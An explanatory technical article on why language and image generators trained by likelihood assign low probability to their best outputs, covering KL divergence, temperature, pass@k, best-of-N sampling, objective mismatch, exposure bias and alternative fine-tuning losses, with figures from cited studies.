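# Why generators trained by likelihood contain good outputs they rarely produce

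## Likelihood, sampling and reward

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or other data. Examples include image generators and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most language models, and many image models, are first trained to give high probability to existing data, such as web pages, books and code. Their users judge them by other standards, such as whether a program runs or a proof has no gaps. A model can give high probability to existing text and still produce its best answers only once in a hundred attempts, or once in a million, and much of current practice is aimed at getting those answers.

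A *generator* is a model that defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given input and can sample from it. *Likelihood training* is the first stage just described. A *base model* is the model after that stage, before any training on a quality score.

### The probability of a whole output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network computes a real number, called a *logit*, for each entry. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

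An autoregressive model, the dominant kind for text, builds the probability of a complete output y from these steps by multiplication:

Q(y | x) = Q(y₁ | x) × Q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Q(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain in *Large Language Models* that any distribution over sequences can be split exactly into next-token steps in this way, so any error in the model comes from its estimates of the single steps. A special end-of-text token also counts as a step, which lets one distribution cover both short and long outputs.

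Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The *log-likelihood* of the three-token answer is log 0.5 + log 0.2 + log 0.9, or about −2.41 with natural logarithms. Values nearer zero mean a more probable output.

### What likelihood training minimises

Write P for the distribution that the data come from and Q for the model. Likelihood training changes the model's parameters so as to raise the average log-probability that Q gives to the training passages. With the sign flipped, that average is the *cross-entropy*, the loss that developers watch fall during training:

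H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, each weighted by how often the data contain it. Cross-entropy has a close relative in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of the gap between two distributions:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)] = H(P, Q) − H(P)

Here H(P) is the entropy of the data, which equals the cross-entropy of a perfect model. H(P) does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the cross-entropy lowers KL(P||Q) by the same amount. Maximising likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P.

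KL is not symmetric, so the order of P and Q matters. The *forward* KL, KL(P||Q), averages over the data, while the *reverse* KL, KL(Q||P), averages over the model's own outputs. Suppose two kinds of answer, A and B, are equally common in the data. A model that puts 0.999 on A and 0.001 on B has a forward KL of about 2.8 and a reverse KL of about 0.7. If the model's probability for B falls to one in a million, the forward KL rises to 6.2 and the reverse KL barely changes. A model that instead puts 0.45 on each of A and B and 0.10 on nonsense, which makes up one in a million of the data, has a forward KL of only about 0.1 but a reverse KL of about 1.1.

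Likelihood training therefore penalizes a model heavily for leaving out something the data contain and only lightly for adding something they do not. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that when a model family is too limited to match P exactly, the forward direction typically yields a model that spreads over all the main kinds of data ("mode-covering"), while the reverse direction often yields one that concentrates on a few ("mode-seeking").

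The forward KL is also more practical because, as Baptista and colleagues point out, developers can estimate it from samples of data alone. The reverse KL requires the value of P(y) for text the model generates, which nobody can compute for human language. It becomes usable when another model replaces P, which is how many later training stages use it.

P measures how often people write something. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". KL is an average, so it can be low even when the model makes a minority of outputs far too rare. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures that minority directly, using a "coverage profile".

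### Sampling and temperature

To produce text, a program draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, computes the next distribution, and repeats until it draws the end token. This procedure, called *sampling*, returns each complete output y with probability Q(y | x). *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. It gives the same text each time, but that may not be the most probable complete text, because a slightly less probable opening can lead to a much more probable continuation.

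*Temperature* sits between the two. Before applying softmax, the program divides every logit by a positive number τ. At τ = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A low temperature concentrates the output on the most probable tokens and a high one makes rarer tokens more likely, good and bad alike, but neither changes the ranking of the candidates at a given step.

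### Reward

A *reward* is a number r(x, y) that scores output y on prompt x, with higher meaning better. Nothing introduced so far measures how good an output is. The reward may come from a program that runs tests, a formula that compares the output with a reference, a person, or a second model trained to predict people's preferences. For now, we assume that it is accurate.

Once a prompt and a reward are fixed, the generator also defines a distribution over rewards. Suppose a model writes a program for an exercise. With probability 0.90 the program fails and earns reward 0, with probability 0.09 it handles half the cases and earns 0.5, and with probability 0.01 it is fully correct and earns 1. The *expected reward*, the average over many samples, is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055.

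That figure makes the model look nearly useless on this exercise, even though 1% of its samples earn the full reward of 1. Another model might earn 0.5 on 11% of its samples and never earn 1. Its expected reward is also 0.055, but it would never produce a full solution, however many times it was sampled. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this difference. It considers the probability that one sample scores above each possible threshold. For the first model, this probability is 0.10 for thresholds from 0 up to just below 0.5, and 0.01 from 0.5 up to just below 1. Plotted against the threshold, these probabilities form a descending staircase. The area under it is the expected reward (half of 0.10 plus half of 0.01, again 0.055), so models with differently shaped staircases can have the same expected reward.

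### Drawing more than once

If one sample succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has probability p = 0.01 of being a fully correct program, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of containing at least one. An even chance takes 69 samples, and a 95% chance takes about 300. When p is small, the chance of at least one correct program in k samples is close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product kp. A model with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs about ten times as many samples to have the same chance.

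Pass@k says that a good output is somewhere in the pile. *Best-of-N* sampling picks one out: the program draws N samples, scores each, and returns the one with the highest reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. All the improvement comes from selection, paid for in extra computation on every prompt. For the programming exercise the figures run like this:

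| Samples drawn | Chance that at least one earns reward 1 | Expected reward of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

With a perfect checker, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. If the scorer makes mistakes, success also depends on whether the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

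Benchmarks report pass@k as an average over many problems, and it has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) brought the measure into wide use with Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The paper shows three exercises on which a single sample from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The mean of those rates is 0.36, and putting it into the formula would give near-certain success within 100 samples. But Codex would still fail the third exercise about 61% of the time, so the true average over the three is close to 80%. Across the benchmark's 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

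Estimating p from a few samples and plugging it into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed the chance that a random choice of k of those samples would include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They also found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 when any of 100 attempts could succeed. A low temperature keeps a single sample close to the model's most probable answer, while a higher one makes it less likely that many of the 100 samples will be near-copies of that answer.

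### Two meanings of "tail"

Researchers describe good outputs as lying in the "tail" of a model's distribution, but they use the word in two senses. In work on decoding, it usually means tokens or whole outputs that the model gives very little probability. In work on reward, it means outputs with a high score, however probable each one is.

The probability of a long output is almost no guide to its quality, because every long output is improbable. If a model's cross-entropy is 1 nat per token, a typical 500-token passage has a probability of about e^(−500), a decimal point followed by more than 200 zeros, whether it is brilliant or dull.

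*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and is tossed 20 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, which occurs only 0.08% of the time. Any particular sequence with 14 heads is about 160 times less probable, but there are 38,760 of them, and together with the sequences that have 13 or 15 heads they occur over 53% of the time. Sampling almost always produces one of a large set of outputs that are each individually rare. Information theory calls this the *typical set*, which *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines as the outputs whose negative log-probability is close to the average.

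Many programs solve the exercise, with different variable names or orders of steps, and the model may give each of these good answers a vanishingly small probability too. The number of samples a user needs depends on their total probability. The *reward tail* is the set of all outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold, and its probability is the chance that one sample falls in the set. For the programming exercise, with the threshold just below 1, that probability is 0.01, regardless of how many programs share it.

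If each sample has a 0.01 probability of being correct, a user with a reliable checker can expect to find a correct program within a few hundred samples. At 0.00001, the same user would need about 70,000 samples for an even chance of finding one. Both probabilities are too low for a user who wants the first sample to be correct. The two questions are why a model trained on many good programs assigns them so little probability, and what can raise it.

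## Why a better likelihood need not mean better outputs

Likelihood training teaches a model to predict existing text accurately, but users want text with a high reward. Relying on likelihood training to produce such text assumes that a model that predicts better will also write better. Researchers have challenged this assumption on four grounds: the data, the weighting of errors, the limits of the model and the way it generates text. Defenders of likelihood have an answer to each objection.

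### The quality of the data

Suppose a training set contains one excellent program for every nine mediocre ones. Only a model that matches those proportions can have a forward KL of zero, so the model with the best possible likelihood writes an excellent program 10% of the time. A model that wrote one half the time would please users more, but its log-likelihood would be about 0.37 nats per program lower.

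*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave this as one reason for using human judgments in training. The OpenAI team started with models trained by likelihood to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by likelihood.

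Labellers gave the top mark on a seven-point scale to 23% of the human summaries, 20% of those from a likelihood-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 45% of those from a feedback model of the same size. Likelihood training had brought the model close to the quality of its data but not above it. Part of the feedback model's gain came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

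One answer is that the likelihood objective works as intended and the problem is the training data. Log-likelihood is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. Anyone who wants better programs can remove the mediocre ones from the training set and keep the objective.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that supports this answer. For any reward between 0 and 1, the model's expected reward is at least that of the data minus the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. Like KL, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the family of models contains the true distribution, the distance shrinks as the training set grows, and it does not depend on the length of the outputs. Because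 the distance is symmetric, the model's expected reward also cannot exceed that of the data by more than this distance. When the distance is small, the model's outputs are therefore about as good as the data on average. This is very useful if experts wrote the data, but less so if the data were scraped indiscriminately from the web.

### Errors that cost the same

The log-loss has no term for reward, so two models can have the same loss even if one produces better outputs. Suppose a summary in the data reads "the bridge reopened on Tuesday". One model assigns probability 1 to every word except the verb, where it splits the probability equally between "reopened" and "opened". Another does the same except that it splits the probability between "Tuesday" and "Thursday" instead. Both lose log 2, or 0.69 nats, on this sentence, but the first model's summary is right with either verb, while the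 second model's gives the wrong day half the time.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that one cause of the gap between likelihood and quality is that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Four years later, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) gave the same reason for training on preferences in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*.

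*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no questions to show that an overconfident model can have worse perplexity than a less accurate one. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss does. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is −0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01, or 0.47 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.85 has a loss of only 0.42 nats, so a developer who chose by perplexity would pick the less accurate model.

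A model's average loss on a long output can be close to zero even when the output contains an error. Veličković and colleagues study the task of copying a string of N bits. They prove that if a standard transformer (the network design behind most language models) copies some endless string with certainty, it copies some other strings wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as N grows. For example, the network barely distinguishes a long run of zeros from the same run with a one at the end, so it ends its copy of the second string with a zero. It gets N − 1 bits right, and averaging divides the loss from the single mistake by N. The team saw this in a small transformer built for the task and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. In a program or a proof, one such mistake can reduce the reward from full to zero.

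How closely perplexity and accuracy move together varies with the test. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that, in compressed language models, the correlation between them was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on such tests depends only on which option the model ranks first, and compression can make every option less probable without changing their order.

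*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no useful relation between perplexity and factual accuracy in generated articles. Models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which adds noise to training to protect individual records, often wrote text with lower perplexity but more factual errors than ordinary models. Perplexity was measured on the generated text, so it reflects fluency more than fit to real data.

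This kind of gap is usually called *objective mismatch*, a term from research on control. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a program learns to predict how a system will respond to each action, then uses its predictions to plan actions that earn a high reward. Developers normally fit the predictor by likelihood, one step ahead at a time. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave the name to the problem that can arise when training optimises one quantity in the hope that another, often uncorrelated with it, will improve too.

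Researchers trained 1,000 predictors for cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but likelihood on data from the full range of possible states showed no clear relation to reward.

Lambert and colleagues then took a cartpole predictor that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward without hurting the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. They proposed giving more weight to predictions near the best trajectory, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Three years later, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed several families of solutions in *A Unified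 View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and still called the best way to learn such a model unresolved. A similar mismatch can arise between a learned reward model and how its developers use it.

Defenders of likelihood can reply that a model with zero KL makes no errors, so the equal weighting of serious and trivial errors matters only while some error remains. The cartpole experiment also had to search deliberately for a bad predictor, which ordinary training does not do. It shows that many models with nearly the same likelihood earn very different rewards, so we cannot choose among them by likelihood alone.

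### A generator that is 99% noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, work out how far likelihood and the quality of samples can come apart, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let p be an excellent model of images and let q produce white noise. Now build a generator that uses p for one image in a hundred, at random, and q for the rest. Its distribution is

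m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Since q(x) is never negative, leaving out the second term can only make the right-hand side smaller:

log m(x) ≥ log [0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore lower than the excellent model's by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, for every image. An image's total log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels while this limit stays fixed, so the penalty is negligible for large images. Even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, two models can differ by thousands of nats. The mixture thus has nearly the same likelihood as the excellent model, even though 99% of its samples are noise. For a 500-token passage of text, the same penalty is less than 0.01 nats per token.

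A model can also produce good samples and have a poor likelihood. A program that stores the training images and returns one at random, with noise too faint to see, produces samples that look real. But it assigns almost no probability to images it has not stored, so its likelihood on new images is very poor. If this program replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real and the likelihood is again within 4.6 nats of p's. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

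Both mixtures are artificial. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier study that did find a correlation between models' likelihoods and how often their samples fooled people. They note that the study used small image patches and only models trained for likelihood, and that the correlation might vanish for a different set of models. Likelihood may still be a fair guide when comparing models of the same kind, trained in the same way.

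They also defend likelihood against their own example. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing part of a real image. By Bayes' rule, each component's weight in the mixture is now multiplied by the probability that component assigns to the visible part. This probability is so much higher under the good model that the 99-to-1 odds in favour of noise hardly matter, and the mixture fills in the missing part almost as well as p alone.

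The same algebra applies to text. A mixture that picks one component for the prompt and answer together would continue a long, well-written prompt as the good model would. If it instead picks a component for each answer after the prompt is given, the prompt doesn't affect the choice, and 99% of the answers are noise.

The mixture is less of a problem for someone who can draw many samples and check them. It lowers the probability of any good output by a factor of at most 100, so about 100 times as many samples give the same chance of success. The same factor limits the loss in log-likelihood to log 100. Likelihood is a weak guide to the quality of the first sample, but a somewhat better guide to what a very large number of samples will contain.

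### A model too limited for its data

In *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) argues that people judge samples by the reverse KL divergence, KL(Q||P), while likelihood training minimises the forward one, KL(P||Q). Here P is the distribution of real images or sentences, and Q is the model's distribution. Suppose a viewer knows P and dislikes a sample in proportion to how surprising it is, −log P(x). The viewer's average dislike of the model's samples is then −Σ Q(x) log P(x). A model could minimise this by always producing the single most probable item, so Huszár subtracts the model's entropy to reward variety, which gives KL(Q||P).

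The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model cannot match the data. Suppose the data form two equal clusters, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model is a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood gives the curve the mean and standard deviation of the whole data set, which are 0 and about 3.04. The curve is therefore highest at 0, where there are almost no data. About half of the model's samples lie more than three cluster standard deviations from the nearest centre, compared with fewer than 0.3% of the data. Minimising the reverse KL would instead fit a narrow curve to one cluster, so nearly every sample would look real, but the model would leave out the other half of the data.

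Huszár gives this as the reason networks trained by likelihood produce sequences unlike anything in the data. Since nobody can compute the reverse KL for real data, Huszár proposes a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL. Adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real samples from generated ones, can approximately minimise these divergences.

That remedy can remove rare good outputs. If excellent programs are one of the small clusters, a model that concentrates on the largest cluster may never write one. Minimizing the forward KL keeps some probability on those programs, but also puts probability on a lot of nonsense between the clusters.

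A bigger model can fit the data more closely, but the fit may have to be very close, because under next-token training a small misfit can grow with the length of the output. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best model in the family has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the data, but log-loss training returns a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the number of tokens. If ε² is 0.0001 and the output has 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of 0.1. They prove that no objective that sums losses on single tokens can avoid such a factor in the worst case. Methods that avoid it exist in theory but need an impractical amount of computation. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be milder on real text.

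### Real prefixes and generated ones

During likelihood training, a model predicts each token from a prefix of real text, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. When it generates, the prefix contains tokens it produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If an early token is odd, the model must continue a text unlike any it has trained on, and its next token may be odder still. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being an error from which the model never recovered, only 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be free of such errors.

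Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed an early fix in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each training step, the model receives the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise a token it has just produced. The target remains the true next token. Training begins with ε near 1 and gradually lowers it, so that the model learns to continue from its own mistakes.

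On a set of captioned photographs, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that was fed only its own tokens from the start of training scored 11.2. Scheduled sampling also helped Bengio and colleagues win a 2015 captioning competition. In the same experiments, dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, improved the log-likelihood but lowered BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 28.1.

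Huszár showed that scheduled sampling is *inconsistent*, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it does not learn the true distribution. Suppose the data consist of two sequences, "ab" and "cd", equally common. When ε is 0, the model is trained to predict the second letter of a real sequence from a first letter it generated itself, which may differ from the real one. After an "a", the target is "b" half the time and "d" half the time. The loss is lowest when the model ignores the first letter, and then half of its outputs are "ad" or "cb", which never occur in the data. With ε at 0.5, the model that minimizes the loss still produces these pairs a quarter of the time. Huszár's guess was that scheduled sampling had done so well in the competition because training stopped long before it reached this optimum.

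Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models trained on Wikipedia articles continue both real prefixes and prefixes the models had generated. They divided the quality of the continuations of real prefixes by the quality of the continuations of generated ones, so a ratio above 1 would indicate exposure bias. With BLEU as the quality measure, the ratio for a transformer stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 and did not rise as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 words. When real prefixes with their words shuffled replaced the generated ones, the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.10, so the test could detect damage. Even after a shuffled prefix, the model often returned to producing reasonable text.

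Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated generation as a learner imitating an expert and found that errors do accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity does not capture the accumulation.

The two findings may partly concern different kinds of failure. The prefixes that He and colleagues used were short, and in open-ended prose almost any fluent continuation is acceptable. In a proof, however, a false step makes the proof invalid even if the model recovers its fluency afterwards.

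Under Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee, teacher forcing does not make errors grow with length if the model family contains the true distribution. In theory, then, errors accumulate because the model cannot fit the data. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, but object that every real model has some error and that teacher forcing cannot stop it from spreading.

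Recent work on video suggests that both sides are partly right. Many video generators produce a few frames at a time, conditioning each batch on the last, and *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes teacher forcing as still their standard training stage. A method called Self Forcing instead trains the model on its own earlier frames. This eases the mismatch, but *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that severe errors still build up once a video runs past the training length. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colours drift and pictures blur even where the mismatch is gone, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause.

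### Repairs to the supervised loss

Two recent methods still train on examples but change what the loss measures. (Others, such as reward-augmented likelihood, build the reward into the objective.) The two methods are for *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, where developers normally use the log-loss again.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, have the model write during training and compare its writing with the real text as a whole. For each prefix taken from the data, the model produces several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the real one, into a long list of numbers φ that summarises its content and form. With n continuations, number j earns the reward

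r_j = 2 φ(y_j)·φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) Σ φ(y_j)·φ(y_i)

where y is the real continuation and the sum runs over the other n − 1 generated ones. The first term is large when a continuation resembles the real text, and the second lowers the reward of a continuation that resembles its siblings. Without the second term, the model could earn a high reward by writing the same thing every time. Training then makes the continuations with higher rewards more probable.

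The method, *energy-based fine-tuning*, needs no checker or human ratings. If φ is rich enough, the method's loss is a strictly proper scoring rule with the same optimum as the log-loss, so it avoids the flaw that Huszár found in scheduled sampling. On programming tasks, Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which here rewards programs that pass their tests. All runs started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

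| Training | Cross-entropy on held-out data | Correct with greedy decoding | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Log-loss fine-tuning | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% |

Log-loss fine-tuning improved the likelihood but did not change greedy accuracy. RLVR raised accuracy by five points but more than doubled the cross-entropy. Energy-based fine-tuning improved both likelihood and accuracy, so improving one need not worsen the other.

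Energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower cross-entropy than even log-loss fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy directly. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to a rescaling of φ that makes their loss behave like KL divergence when the model is already close to the data. On raw Python files without tests, where RLVR cannot be used, the two methods ended with almost the same cross-entropy, 0.499 for energy-based and 0.501 for log-loss fine-tuning. But single samples were correct 52.4% of the time after energy-based fine-tuning and 46.7% after log-loss fine-tuning. Energy-based fine-tuning is slower per update because the model has to generate text as it trains, and the experiments only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters.

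Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, make a simpler change. They replace −log p, the loss on a token to which the model gives probability p, with a member of the family

f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes the log-loss, and at α = 1 it is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The loss pushes up the correct token's logit with strength p^α (1 − p). With the log-loss, the push is 0.99 for a token at p = 0.01 and 0.5 for one at p = 0.5, so the tokens with the lowest probability affect training most. With 1 − p, the pushes are 0.0099 and 0.25, so very unlikely tokens have little effect.

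Which loss works better depends on how capable the base model already is in the subject, which Li and colleagues measure by the average probability it gives to the training examples. For mathematics this was around 0.8, and 1 − p worked much better than the log-loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.0% over five sets of problems before fine-tuning, 17.0% after training with the log-loss and 32.8% after training with 1 − p. Training with the log-loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2 gave 32.0%, so the improbable tokens caused most of the log-loss's shortfall.

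On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, neither loss was consistently better. On puzzles where the model has to read words drawn in text characters, the average was about 0.01 and the log-loss did better instead. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of these puzzles after training with the log-loss and none after training with 1 − p.

When a strong model assigns a token low probability, the token often reflects an accident of how one author wrote a solution, and much of the training signal from log-loss goes toward copying it. When a weak model assigns a token low probability, the token is usually something the model has yet to learn. The heavy penalty on improbable tokens is therefore a defect for strong models but necessary for weak ones. Li and colleagues caution that average probability is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge, since a model can be confident and wrong.

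Unlike the log-loss, the loss 1 − p is not a proper scoring rule. If one token follows a prefix 60% of the time and another follows it 40%, a model minimises its expected loss by giving the first token a probability of 1. A model that fully minimised this loss would help a user who takes one answer, but a user who draws a hundred would never get the less common answer.

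## How good outputs end up with little probability

An excellent answer can have little probability because few of the people who wrote the training data could have produced it. It can also be improbable because it requires many correct steps in a row, or because the data contained too few examples of it. How much this matters depends on how many samples the user can draw.

### A mixture of authors

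Text on the web comes from people of very different ability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, model this by supposing that k authors answer the same prompts and that each answer in the data comes from one of them, picked at random. If author i gives answer y with probability f_i(y | x), the data distribution is the average

P(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

A model that matches this distribution has an expected reward equal to the mean of the authors' expected rewards, so its ordinary samples cannot score higher on average than the best author's.

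Suppose one author in ten is an expert who writes a correct proof 90% of the time, and the other nine manage it 1% of the time. A model that learns to imitate this mix of authors writes a correct proof 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9% of the time. It can write everything the expert can, but it writes like the expert in only one attempt out of ten.

As in the mixture of good images and noise, the prompt can change these odds. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets each author's weight in the average depend on the prompt. If experts use a certain phrasing 20 times as often as novices do, a prompt in that phrasing raises the experts' weight from 0.1 to 0.69 by Bayes' rule, and 62% of the proofs are correct. For two authors, Abreu and colleagues prove that sampling can beat both only if the author who is better on a prompt also tends to be the more likely source of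 text about it.

The weight the model gives to each kind of writer shifts as it generates text. If the opening lines of a proof read like a novice's, the model gives novices more weight in what follows, so a clumsy start makes a good ending less likely.

Lowering the temperature can make a model perform better than the best author in its training data when the authors make different mistakes. The right answer is then the most common one, and low-temperature sampling works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on online chess games whose players were rated at most 1000 or at most 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both models played at a rating of around 1500. In simulations by Abreu and colleagues, 100 authors each knew 20% of the facts, yet greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single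 author.

Voting doesn't help when only a minority give the excellent answer. If the nine novices all make the same mistake in the proof, that mistake wins the vote, and lowering the temperature makes the correct proof even rarer.

### Labelling quality during training

Developers can also add a signal of quality on purpose, rather than rely on wording that signals it by accident. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split training documents into sentences or lines, scored each one automatically, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They then trained the model on the marked text with the usual log-loss. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue.

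The models were very small by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion training tokens. When the score measured toxicity, the average toxicity of the samples fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels later. In a test on leaking personal information, the leak rate was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in a second phase.

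Discarding the bad documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. A model still learns about the world from labelled text, even when the label marks the text as something not to imitate.

This is good evidence that labels can steer a model away from a small share of bad text, but weaker evidence that they can steer it toward a small share of excellent text. The labels for code showed only whether the code followed a style guide, and the model trained with them solved fewer programming problems than an ordinary one.

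Later work has mostly added labels to train faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it and reported a speed-up of up to 33%. Prompting the trained model with a suitable address also improved its results.

The evidence on quality scores is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that they made no noticeable difference. Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (2025) reported that coarse scores had no effect, but that a model trained with fine-grained scores performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion.

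Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with a label showing which grammar had produced each text. The labels made the models worse at working out the grammar from a short passage. In terms of the mixture, a model that always sees the author's name gets less practice at inferring the author from the text.

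Developers have nevertheless used this practice in large training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained on documents that were each preceded by labels for type, language, subject and source, though the listed labels do not include a quality score.

### Small errors over many steps

Even if every author in the data is an expert, a long correct solution can be improbable because one wrong step ruins it. Suppose a model gets each of 200 steps right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The whole solution is then right with probability 0.98^200, or 1.8%. At 0.99 per step, the probability is 13.4%. A user needs 40 samples from the weaker model, or 5 from the stronger one, for an even chance of at least one correct solution.

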